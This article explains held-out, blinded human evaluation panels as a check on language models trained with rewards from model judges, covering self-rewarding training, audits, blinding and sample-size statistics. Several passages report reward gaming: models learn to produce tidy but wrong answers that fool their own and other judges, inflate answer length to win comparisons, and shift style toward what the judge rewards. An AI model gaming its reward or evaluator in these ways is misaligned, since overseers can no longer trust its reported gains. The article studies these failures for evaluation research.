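# Held-out human evaluation panels as ground truth for self-improving language models

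## Models trained on their own judgements, and why people are asked to check

A held-out human evaluation panel is a group of people who compare answers from two language models without knowing which model wrote which. Their verdicts are not used in training. The panel is used to check training in which a language model does the grading instead of a person.

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train them further to give more useful answers, which requires some way to tell which answers are better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers fit a separate scoring program to those comparisons and train the model to score well on it. Human comparisons take time and money, and models have become fairly good at comparing answers, so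 developers increasingly let them do it. A language model that scores or compares answers, whether to supply the reward in training or to evaluate the trained model, is a *model judge*.

In *self-rewarding training*, a model writes answers, scores them, and then learns to prefer the ones it scored highest. This will probably raise the scores the model gives its own answers, but those scores cannot show whether it has improved at anything else.

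### The self-rewarding loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, proposed the method because human comparisons limit a scoring program that developers fit to them once and then freeze. A judge that is part of the model might improve along with it.

They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and taught it both roles with data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. The data came to 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 worked examples of grading that agreed with the human rankings. Then the loop began:

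1. A fixed model writes new prompts in imitation of the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four different answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer out of 5, using a rubric that adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its grades vary from one run to the next, so it grades every answer three times and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt form a pair. If the scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
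5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, adjusts the model so that the better-scored answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

The adjusted model then replaces the old one as both writer and judge. Yuan and colleagues compared three *checkpoints*, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The first iteration was the model after its initial lessons, the second was the model after one pass through the loop on 3,964 pairs, and the third was the model after another pass on 6,942 pairs.

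People still influence a model that trains on its own judgements, but no person looks at its new answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that many self-trained judges still depend on initial supervised training, on prompts that people wrote or on a judging format that people designed.

Released models use versions of the same idea. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had its 2024 model vote on its own answers to open-ended questions and used the votes as feedback. The company dropped the separate scoring program for the model's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Rules and test cases still grade the tasks that are easy to verify. On other tasks, the model in training judges its own answers, and it is trained on both answering and judging with only a small set of human annotations.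 In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) add Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, two other Chinese models, to the list of systems trained on model judges. They note that none of these developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right.

### Gains by a model judge's count

To find out whether a checkpoint has improved, developers compare it with a *baseline*, a fixed earlier model. Both models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The checkpoint's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, excluding ties.

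Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare answers from successive iterations of their model on 256 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The second iteration won 55.5% of its comparisons with the first, lost 11.7% and tied the rest, a win rate of about 83% if ties are excluded. The third iteration beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The model also seemed to become a better judge. It ordered pairs of answers as human rankers had 78.7% of the time at the first iteration and 81.7% at the third.

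These differences are very large, but they may not reflect quality, because model judges tend to favour long answers and the answers grew longer. The average length rose from 1,092 characters at the first iteration to 1,552 at the second and 2,552 at the third. Yuan and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They also noted that a language model had supplied both the training reward and much of the final evaluation, which called for deeper analysis than they had done, although in a small blind check of their own they agreed with GPT-4 about the direction of the differences. Tests with fixed right answers showed no improvement comparable to the 83% win rate, and the trend was flat or slightly downward. Between the first and third iterations, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the science questions of the ARC challenge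 set. Yuan and colleagues regard these scores as roughly stable and suggest that the training prompts had little to do with such tests, which may well be right.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up that calls the growth a "length explosion", repeated a late round of self-rewarding training on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, while varying how strongly a rule favoured shorter answers. With the strong rule, answers averaged 1,806 characters and won 32.0% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. Without the rule, they averaged 2,063 characters and won 36.1%, but the length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 35.8% to 34.7%. The extra 250 or so characters therefore came with a win rate four points higher and no sign of better content. Answers in the original experiment had grown by almost 1,500 characters. The models and opponents differ, so nobody can simply subtract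 one effect from the other, but length could plausibly account for a good part of the original gain.

The same follow-up shows that a judge's scores can rise without any improvement in the answers. Its researchers also trained the model to judge by having it choose between its own judgements, and then had the successive judges grade answers from the original, untrained Llama model. The average grade rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 after two rounds because the judge had become more generous.

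### The hidden-answer audit

A *judge-relative gain* is a rise in the model judge's scores that an independent measure of quality does not confirm. Mathematics is a convenient source of such a measure, and Zhou (2026) used mathematics for an audit in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the task was GSM8K. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and then, acting as judge, scored each one for correctness without seeing the answer key. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with DPO, in two rounds of 128 questions each. Zhou kept the correct answers to 1,319 separate test questions out of all prompts and training signals, and used them only to count how many questions the model answered correctly before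 and after training.

The judge accepted 72% of the answers before training and 94% afterwards, but the share that was correct was 21% before and 20% after. Three repetitions from different random starting points gave nearly the same result.

The arithmetic behind the gap is simple, and it explains where to expect a large one. Write *a* for the model's true accuracy, *f* for the judge's *false positive rate* (the share of wrong answers that it accepts as right) and *m* for the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, and subtracting the true accuracy leaves

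gap = (1 − a)f − am.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. Training left a unchanged but raised f to about 0.91, and the gap grew to 0.74. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, so the largest possible gap is small for a model that is nearly always right.

To test whether the model had only found a quirk of its own judge, Zhou showed the answers to other judges that had not been used in the training.

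| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B (same family, larger) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

The effect on the Llama judge is much weaker than on the others, so part of what the model learned seems to be specific to its own family, though the rest transfers. Using all three families as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that got past all three rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3-14B, which was not among the three, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy but had incorrect arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so length does not explain the increase.

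In a control experiment, Zhou ran the same training using the answer key instead of the judge to supply the reward. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate had risen by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The widening gap therefore came from the judge's reward rather than from DPO itself.

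The inflation was small or absent in some settings. The accuracy of 21% was artificial, because Zhou had told the model to reply tersely with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, to create room for error. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was already 89% truthful, the judge's pass rate ended up slightly below the true figure. A Llama model trained on its own verdicts showed a weaker effect, apparently because it judged its own work more strictly from the start. Of five runs with a Gemma model, three showed the inflation clearly and two did not show it at all.

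The gap of 0.74 therefore comes from a deliberately vulnerable setup, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the training of a commercial model. The audit shows that an apparent improvement can consist entirely of judge-relative gain, and that adding a few more model judges may not reveal this. The reassuring settings are less interesting because the model was nearly always right to begin with in most of them, and developers will want a model to improve itself on problems it often gets wrong.

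Training on a model judge's rewards can also produce real gains. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with rewards from a separate, larger judge that never saw the answer key. They had calibrated this judge on 1,024 labelled answers and then frozen it. True accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, level with the 76.9% from training on the answer key, while a random reward added less than a point. When they trained only on problems that the model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. On average it gave answers a 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were, and the gain in accuracy shrank to about two points. A judge's reward can thus produce a gain that is entirely real or one that exists only in the judge's scores, and those scores rise in both cases. In both experiments, the researchers needed an answer key to tell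 which had happened.

### From answer keys to people

In mathematics, an answer key settles whether an answer is correct because everyone who checks compares only the final number and gets the same result, however the answer looks. Zhou's most effective remedy works in the same way. When the judge had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the model's, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution before scoring. But the remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem and there is a final answer to match.

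Most of what people ask of language models has no single correct answer. Two good replies to a request for advice, an explanation or a cover letter will have few sentences in common, so a judge gains little by writing its own reply first. Researchers can still count particular properties of the text, and sometimes that is enough to expose a problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian-language model trained against a separate model judge. The training improved its knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but when the reply was meant to be in English, the share of replies in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model was often copying the Indian-language source instead. The developers noticed because script is easy to check, unlike persuasiveness, tact or clarity.

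In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model to write open-ended arguments about moral dilemmas, using the model itself as the judge. They first checked the judge against human ratings. Where people strongly preferred one of two arguments, and the judge gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with them 93% of the time. Training then moved the model's style towards what the judge rewarded, with more "must" and "should" and fewer concessions. Its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story stayed about the same (45.3% of cases before, 44.0% after), and its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. So a judge's agreement with people before training doesn't guarantee what training on its verdicts will produce. But picking the moral of a fable is a different skill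 from arguing well, and the arguments may have improved even as the fable scores fell. People would have to read the arguments to find out, because a multiple-choice test can't measure how good they are.

This is the case for a *human panel*, a group of people who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The panel is an independent check only if its verdicts are *held out*, meaning that nobody uses them to train the model, to train its judge or to choose between checkpoints. A model trained on the panel's verdicts, directly or through its judge, is being trained to win the panel's approval. The problem with choosing between checkpoints is easier to overlook, but Zhou also measured the effect of selection without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and its own verdicts decided which to keep. The gap between the judge's pass rate and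 the true one grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.59 with a choice of 16, while the share of programs that worked barely changed (27% against 29%). Picking one checkpoint out of ten is a much milder form of selection, but it has an effect in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare checkpoints every 200 training steps and choose between them, so Claude 2's verdicts were not held out.

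Researchers who study self-improvement in games can use a program to impose the same separation. In *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, a model plays seven text games and estimates the value of its own moves, while a program computes the true scores and hides them from the model. When the researchers tested the models on stricter, unseen versions of the games, they found that improvement was "neither automatic nor uniform". A human panel is meant to serve the same purpose for advice and explanations as the scoring program does for games such as Minesweeper.

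Developers who rely on a panel in this way treat it as *ground truth*, the reference against which they check every other measurement. If the panel prefers a checkpoint to its baseline, they conclude that the checkpoint is better, whatever score the model judge gives. If the panel sees no difference, they conclude that any gain the judge found was an improvement only by that judge's standards. If "better" just means that people like the answers more, the panel measures this directly, and the only worry is whether it included enough people, and the right ones. But the panel can also be wrong when "better" includes being correct or being useful a week later.

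On the second understanding, a panel must be held out, but that alone does not make it reliable. The Llama and Gemma judges in Zhou's audit also had no influence on the training, yet they accepted more wrong answers after it than before, because they responded to the same signs of plausibility as the judge that supplied the reward. People respond to tidy, confident writing too, and whether they resist it better than a model does depends on what they know about the subject and how closely they read. The differences they have to detect may also be small late in training. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difference in score between the best and worst answers shrank ninefold over four rounds of the self-rewarding loop, which leaves less to learn from in each further round.

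## How a blinded panel is run

A panel's main result is the checkpoint's win rate against its baseline. Many things besides quality can affect this rate, and each step of the protocol guards against one or two of them.

### From prompts to verdicts

The panel needs prompts that training never used, because a model can get better at prompts it has practised without getting better at others. In self-rewarding training, the model writes training prompts, and these can include near-copies of test prompts. Developers therefore have to search the generated prompts for close matches as well as exact ones. They should also choose the test prompts at random, so that nobody can favour prompts that suit the new model. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models act on the values they state, drew 60 scenarios at random from 500 and reported the random seed so that others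 could repeat the draw. A small random sample can miss whole kinds of task. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) started with 20 pairs, then added 30 more to even out model families and genres, without looking at quality scores when choosing them.

The checkpoint and the baseline then answer each prompt once, under the same settings. If developers generate several answers and show the best, the panel measures their selection as well as the model. Length limits also need care, since a model that has learned to write more will reach the limit more often, and raters will mark it down for stopping mid-sentence. Sometimes a model returns nothing. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where language models rank one another's answers, researchers left such cases out and acknowledged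 that this could bias the sample. For a panel, it seems better to count a failure as a loss, since a user would experience it as one.

Next, the developers remove anything that identifies the source, including the model's name for itself, file names, and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed program to remove the reasoning and evaluated only the final answer. *EvoRS* (2026), which covers a method in which the scoring system changes along with the model, also lists file paths and training scores among the things to hide. The researchers opened the key linking answers to models only after all the rankings in a batch were complete. Raters who see the training scores may follow the model judge's opinion, and the panel is then no longer an independent check. In the creative-writing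 study, raters also could not see each other's verdicts.

Raters see the two answers side by side, and a computer decides at random which goes on the left. Suppose a tired rater picks the left answer in a fifth of the pairs regardless of quality, and the checkpoint would win 55% of the rest. If the checkpoint is always on the left, it wins 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 55% = 64%. With random sides it wins 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 55% = 54%, so the bias becomes noise that makes a real difference look slightly smaller. The computer should choose the sides separately for each pair, because otherwise a rater who recognises the checkpoint once knows where it will be for the rest of the session. *WorldJen* (2026), a comparison of video-generating models, did this and also did not tell raters how many models were being compared.

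Raters should also be assigned to pairs at random, and no one should judge too many pairs, or the panel will mostly measure that person's taste. The Canadian developer Cohere had about 65 people contribute to each evaluation of 800 samples, according to *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, could mark common faults, and then chose among "much better", "slightly better" and "tie". Cohere found that separating "much better" from "slightly better" did not change the ranking of models but made raters more confident in their choices.

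The option of a tie prevents raters from tossing a mental coin when they see no difference. But there are two ways to count ties, and they give very different figures. In GPT-4's comparison of the last two iterations of the self-rewarding model, the later one won 47.7% and lost 12.5%. Leaving out the ties gives a win rate of 79%. Cohere counts a tie as half a win, and by that rule the same verdicts give 68%. In general, if *t* is the share of ties,

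margin with ties as half = (1 − t) × margin with ties left out.

A panel that reports its share of ties lets readers convert one figure into the other.

When several people judge the same pair, developers must also combine their votes. *ActReview* (2026), which trained a model to write peer reviews, averaged two raters' scores, so the result reflected any disagreement between them. A majority vote discards that information and tends to exaggerate the raters' preference. If each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of preferring the checkpoint, the majority prefers it 65% of the time. This is harmless if everyone knows about it, but a win rate from majority votes is not comparable with one from single verdicts.

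Finally, the model judge compares the same pairs as the panel, under the same rules. If the judge prefers the checkpoint in 80% of the pairs and the panel prefers it in 55%, the difference is a judge-relative gain of 25 points. If the judge and the panel had worked on different prompts, the prompts could explain the difference just as well. For this reason, *ActReview* gave its raters the same questions and options as the model judge, GPT-5.4.

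### The panel in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*

Yuan and colleagues drew 50 instructions at random from the 256 test prompts in their GPT-4 evaluation. The baseline was a version of Llama 2 70B trained only on the human-written answers. For every instruction, they paired the baseline's answer with the answer from each of the three iterations, which made 150 pairs. Three raters, all co-authors of the paper, judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority decided.

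The lead over the baseline grew with each iteration. GPT-4's evaluation on the full set of prompts had produced the same ranking. In that evaluation, the first iteration and the baseline each won about 31% of comparisons, while the second iteration beat the baseline by 49.2% to 14.5% and the third by 62.5% to 9.8%.

The design handles some problems well. The random draw rules out hand-picked instructions, and with a majority vote, one careless verdict seldom decides a pair. Most importantly, the raters were people, so the result cannot come from a preference that only language models share. The panel also seems to have been held out, since a language model's verdicts had decided which checkpoints to keep.

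Using the authors as raters is the obvious weakness. They knew what the experiment was meant to show, and they probably knew that each iteration wrote longer answers than the last, so they could make a good guess at which answer came from the later iteration. They may have favoured that answer without meaning to, which is the kind of bias blinding is meant to prevent.

The assignment of raters may also have revealed which answers came from the baseline. Each instruction appeared in three pairs, and three raters judged each pair, so it needed nine verdicts. The paper has only seven authors to give them, so at least one must have judged the same instruction more than once. If the baseline answered each instruction only once, as would be natural, that rater saw the same answer again and could tell it was the baseline's. With nine or more raters, nobody would have needed to judge the same instruction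 twice.

None of this casts doubt on the direction of the result, because the differences in GPT-4's judgments were very large. But with 50 instructions, the panel could detect only a large difference, and it could not show how much of the preference was for longer responses.

### Panels in later work

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete panel in recent work on self-improvement. Its method, SpyRL, turns writing into a party game with five players, all run by the model in training. Each player writes a story from the same prompt, but one player, the spy, sees it with a fifth of the text masked. The players then vote on who the spy was, and the more votes a story gets, the lower its reward. Votes can be checked because the spy's identity is known, but a story's reward still depends on how other copies of the model judge it.

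Ten PhD students each judged answers to 40 of the 400 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four anonymous answers, one each from the untrained model (Qwen3-4B), SpyRL and two rival self-play methods. Half the prompts came from WritingPrompts, which also supplied the training material, and half from WritingBench, which was not used in training. The raters preferred SpyRL's answer to the untrained model's 80.0% of the time on the first set and 85.0% on the second, so the gain does not seem to depend on familiar prompts. GPT-4o, the model judge, preferred SpyRL's answer 81.3% and 75.1% of the time. People saw about as large a gain as GPT-4o did on the first set and a larger one on the second, so there is no sign that the gain exists only in the model judge's ratings.

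GPT-4o's agreement with the raters on individual stories is easy to overrate, because SpyRL won almost four fifths of the time and a judge that always chose it would also do well. GPT-4o found 93.8% of the cases in which a person preferred SpyRL's story, and 91.0% of its own choices of SpyRL agreed with the person's. These figures imply that GPT-4o chose SpyRL's story in about a third of the cases in which people preferred the other one, which would be a serious fault in a closer contest.

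*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared small models trained with different scoring programs. Human raters and a model judge ranked most of them similarly, but disagreed about a model that had learned to write at length because its scoring program rewarded this. The model judge gave it high scores, while the human raters put it second to last and often complained that its answers were wordy and still incomplete. By contrast, *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), which used a model judge's rewards for training, reports that human judgements and automatic scores agreed well.

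The table compares the panels in work on models trained with rewards from a model or a rubric.

| Work | Prompts | Raters | Blinding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 50, with three pairs each | Authors, three per pair | Source hidden | Later iterations further ahead of the baseline |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | 400, with four answers each | Ten PhD students, one per prompt | Source hidden | 80% and 85% wins over the untrained model |
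| *ActReview* | 200 | Two graduate-level reviewers per comparison | Source hidden, sides random | Same verdict from both raters in 93% of cases |
| *EvoRS* | 20 groups of four answers | Human reviewers | Source, scores and file paths hidden, order random | A check on three model judges, which ranked 480 groups |

In other papers, the main results on open-ended prompts come only from model judges. Wang and colleagues, in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used GPT-4o to judge all three of their main tests, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses GPT-4. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, trained a model to revise its own answers and report a 63.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of everyday requests judged by a model. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained models on tasks written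 by another copy of the model and used GPT-5.4-mini to score all eight of their open-ended tests. Weng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge three such tests, and all four of their models improved on each. *J-Zero* (2026), which describes a similar method, compares the model's self-generated preference labels with verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8. An outside judge is better than having the model judge itself, but Zhou's audit found that wrong answers that fool one model tend to fool others.

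### When raters recognise the source

An answer keeps its style when the model's name is removed, and training changes that style. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed families of models through successive stages of training and found that their writing became more predictable. Self-rewarding training can also explicitly reward a recognisable style. The rubric that Yuan and colleagues used awards the fourth of its five points to an answer "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". SpyRL's players were told to write 300 to 500 words with a turning point and a payoff. A rater who reads 40 sets of four stories has many chances to notice such habits. Even expert graders in OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, could sometimes recognise a model by its style.

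Recognizing which model wrote a text does harm only if it changes the verdict. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and one another's writing with no labels, true labels and false labels. Claude preferred its own text 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with true labels. When the same text was labeled as Gemini's, the figure dropped to about 18%. ChatGPT's preference for its own text instead fell from 50% without labels to about 45% with true ones.

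That experiment shows that a name can outweigh the text, but it doesn't show how strongly people would react, because all its raters were language models. Unlike readers who wonder whether a person or a machine wrote something, people on a panel compare two machine-written answers, so a general dislike of AI writing would count against both. But the belief that one answer comes from the newer model could bias a rater, especially one who works for the company that made that model.

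Developers can measure how much knowing the source affects verdicts by showing a random subset of the pairs with true labels. If the checkpoint wins 54% of the unlabelled pairs and 60% of the labelled ones, full knowledge of the source adds six percentage points to its win rate, and partial recognition probably adds less. This requires extra verdicts. Raters who have seen the labels have learned what each model sounds like, so they should not return to the blinded part.

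An easier test is to ask raters, after their verdict, which answer they think came from the newer model. If they can't tell, half their guesses should be right, but a higher share does not prove that blinding failed. Many raters will assume that the newer model is better and name the answer they preferred. If they all do this, the share of right guesses equals the newer model's win rate, so a checkpoint that wins 60% of the time produces 60% right guesses even if nobody recognises its answers. It is therefore more useful to look at the comparisons where the rater preferred the baseline. Raters who name the answer they preferred will always be wrong there, so frequent right guesses mean that something other than quality revealed the source. The question should come at the end of a session, because raters who expect it will start looking for clues.

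Developers can also try to remove the clues. The consensus framework strips out formatting and marks of style "where possible". *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats an experiment that goes further, replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers to see whether a model judge still favours its own. A panel could have a third model rewrite both answers in the same plain style. But the rewriting may correct mistakes or introduce new ones. It also removes differences in clarity and tone that users would notice, so a panel that reads paraphrases cannot tell whether training made the original answers more pleasant to read.

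### Length

Length is the easiest clue for raters to spot, and training rewards it when model judges prefer longer answers. Kwan and colleagues normally reduce the reward for answers above 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), until only a twentieth of the content score remains at 2,048 tokens. Without this penalty, their strongest model learned to shorten its private reasoning to make room for a longer visible answer. By the third round, its average score had fallen from 37.7 to 32.8, while with the penalty it reached 43.1.

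The wordy model came second to last, so human raters do not always prefer the longer answer. But a long answer can look more thorough to someone who skims it, so a panel needs a way to check whether raters are favoring answers for their length.

The usual way is a statistical adjustment. In its simplest form, the analyst fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βd,

where *p* is the chance that the checkpoint wins a pair and *d* is how much longer its answer is. The number β measures how strongly extra length goes with winning, and α gives the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose the checkpoint wins 57% of pairs in which its answer is 500 characters longer, and 500 characters are worth 0.2 on the left-hand scale. At equal length it would then win about 52%.

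Correcting for length can change the conclusion. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4. Training raised the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 6.0% to 29.4%, or from 8.7% to 27.9% after the correction, so most of the gain remained. The 3-billion version's win rate rose from 2.9% to 8.2%, but only from 3.0% to 3.4% after the correction, so almost all of its gain was associated with answer length.

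The gain may still be real. Adding a warning about a dangerous drug combination makes an answer both longer and better, but the adjustment uses only the number of characters, so it treats the warning the same as padding. When training improves answers by making them more complete, correcting for length removes part of the improvement that the panel was supposed to measure.

Matching has the same drawback. The analyst keeps only pairs of answers that are roughly equal in length, which needs no equation but throws away verdicts people have given. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative, because two models are more likely to write equally long answers to a simple factual question than to a request for an essay.

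The cleanest solution is to keep answer length steady during training, so that there is little to correct afterwards. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this when choosing the pairs of answers the model learns from. Among the answers with nearly the highest score, it takes the shortest as the good example, and among those with nearly the lowest, it takes the longest as the bad one. Over training, the average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters, while the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.6% to 39.5%. Corrected for length, the rise was almost the same, from 22.9% to 39.4%. GPT-4 was the judge, so people still need to confirm the gain, but length should have little effect on their judgments.

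Many models have no such rule, so a panel can report both the raw and the adjusted win rate and ask its raters questions that help explain the difference. Cohere's raters already mark common faults in each answer, and ticking a box for "too long" or "leaves something out" would take them a few seconds. If the checkpoint wins mainly where raters say the baseline left something out, the extra length is probably part of the improvement. If it wins even where they call its answer too long, length is unlikely to be the reason.

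## How many judgements it takes to detect a small gain

If a panel prefers the checkpoint in 54% of comparisons, the checkpoint may be better, or the result may be due to chance. When raters compare two equally good models on 100 prompts, one of the models wins at least 60 times in about 6% of panels. Developers therefore need to know how easily chance could produce a given win rate, preferably before they pay for the panel.

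A win rate is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if a panel comparing two equally good models would produce a result at least that far from 50% no more than 5% of the time. *Power* is the probability that a panel reaches significance when a difference of a stated size exists. A panel with 90% power for a 55% win rate will miss one in ten checkpoints whose true win rate is 55%. It will miss far more of those whose true win rate is 52%, so a power figure means little without the size of the difference.

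### The sample-size formula

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The panel's win rate is then an estimate of what developers want to know, which is how often raters would prefer the checkpoint across the whole population of prompts.

Call the true win rate 0.5 + δ, where δ is the margin, and suppose the panel gives *n* verdicts, each on a different prompt, with ties left out. Each verdict is like a toss of a slightly biased coin. If the true rate is not far from 50%, the observed win rate varies around it with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 verdicts and half a point for 10,000. Two requirements then fix *n*:

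1. For significance at the 5% level, the observed margin must be at least z₁ = 1.96 standard deviations, or z₁/(2√n).
2. For 90% power, the true margin must lie a further z₂ = 1.28 standard deviations above that threshold, because a normally distributed result falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time.

Together they give δ = (z₁ + z₂)/(2√n), and therefore

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²).

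At 5% significance and 90% power, the required number of comparisons is about 2.63/δ², where δ is the win rate minus 0.5. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the same formula for planning human comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether model judges favour their own medical answers, estimated that detecting a 65% win rate takes about 114 comparisons, close to the formula's 117.

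| True win rate | Margin | Judgements for 90% power | Judgements for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 50 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 117 | 88 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 197 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,051 | 785 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,568 | 4,906 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 26,300 | about 19,600 |

Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements needed. Everything else in the formula has much less effect. Accepting 80% power reduces the number by a quarter. Testing only for a gain, rather than for a difference in either direction, reduces it by about 18%, but such a test cannot establish that training made the model worse, which self-rewarding training may well do.

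The table counts only decisive judgements. Lee found that on Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote, 21% of votes on the typical close pair of models were ties, compared with 11% for pairs in general. At the 21% rate, a panel would need about 8,300 judgements to get 6,568 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win does not change the total, because it shrinks the margin and the noise together.

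The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. Several verdicts on one prompt provide less information than the same number on separate prompts, and so do verdicts on prompts that resemble one another. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. A panel with standard errors three times as large needs nine times as many judgements to reach the same precision.

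A correlation that runs through the whole panel is worse, because more judgements do not average it away. Lee calculated that if every pair of verdicts had a correlation of 0.0001, the number of judgements needed to detect a 55% win rate would rise from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgements would be enough. Raters who share a taste that most users lack could produce such a correlation. Lee found practically no dependence in the Arena votes, but the check had little chance of detecting any, because it compared votes on the same prompt and more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models.

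### What 50 judgements can show

With 50 decisive judgements and 80% power, the formula gives a margin of 0.198, so the panel reliably detects only win rates of about 70% or more. A checkpoint that truly wins 60% of the time has roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching significance, and one that wins 55% has less than a one-in-ten chance.

A small panel can be enough early in training. With ties excluded, Yuan and colleagues' second and third iterations won 77% and 86% of comparisons with the baseline when GPT-4 was the judge. If people saw gains anywhere near as large, the 50 instructions in the study's human check would usually be enough to confirm them. They would be almost useless for deciding whether a tenth iteration was slightly better than a ninth.

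Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic, concluding in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that 50 articles were enough to identify the preferred model. They hired people to rank three models' summaries of 100 news articles from each of three sources, then drew random subsets of those articles. In subsets of 50, people preferred the same model as in the full set.

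This is right for large differences, such as GPT-4's 79% win rate over the much weaker StableLM on one of the sources. But subsets of the same 100 articles can only show that a smaller panel would agree with the larger one, which may itself be wrong. StableLM beat a third model, FlanT5, by 54% to 46%, and by the formula, detecting a margin that small takes about 1,640 judgements. When the raters were asked to imagine monitoring the news for important events, FlanT5 led by 53% to 47%. Neither lead is significant on 100 articles, so the reversal may be due to chance.

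StableLM won 21% of its comparisons with GPT-4 overall but 76% when raters chose the summary that best captured the main details. This reversal is far too large to be sampling noise. A larger panel would not have reconciled the figures, because the raters were answering different questions.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Developers often compare every checkpoint with the same baseline and then subtract one win rate from another. Suppose one checkpoint wins 52% of its comparisons with the baseline and another wins 50%. Each figure has its own random error, and the variances add, so the requirement for a difference *d* between two independent win rates near 50% is

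n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (2d²) for each checkpoint.

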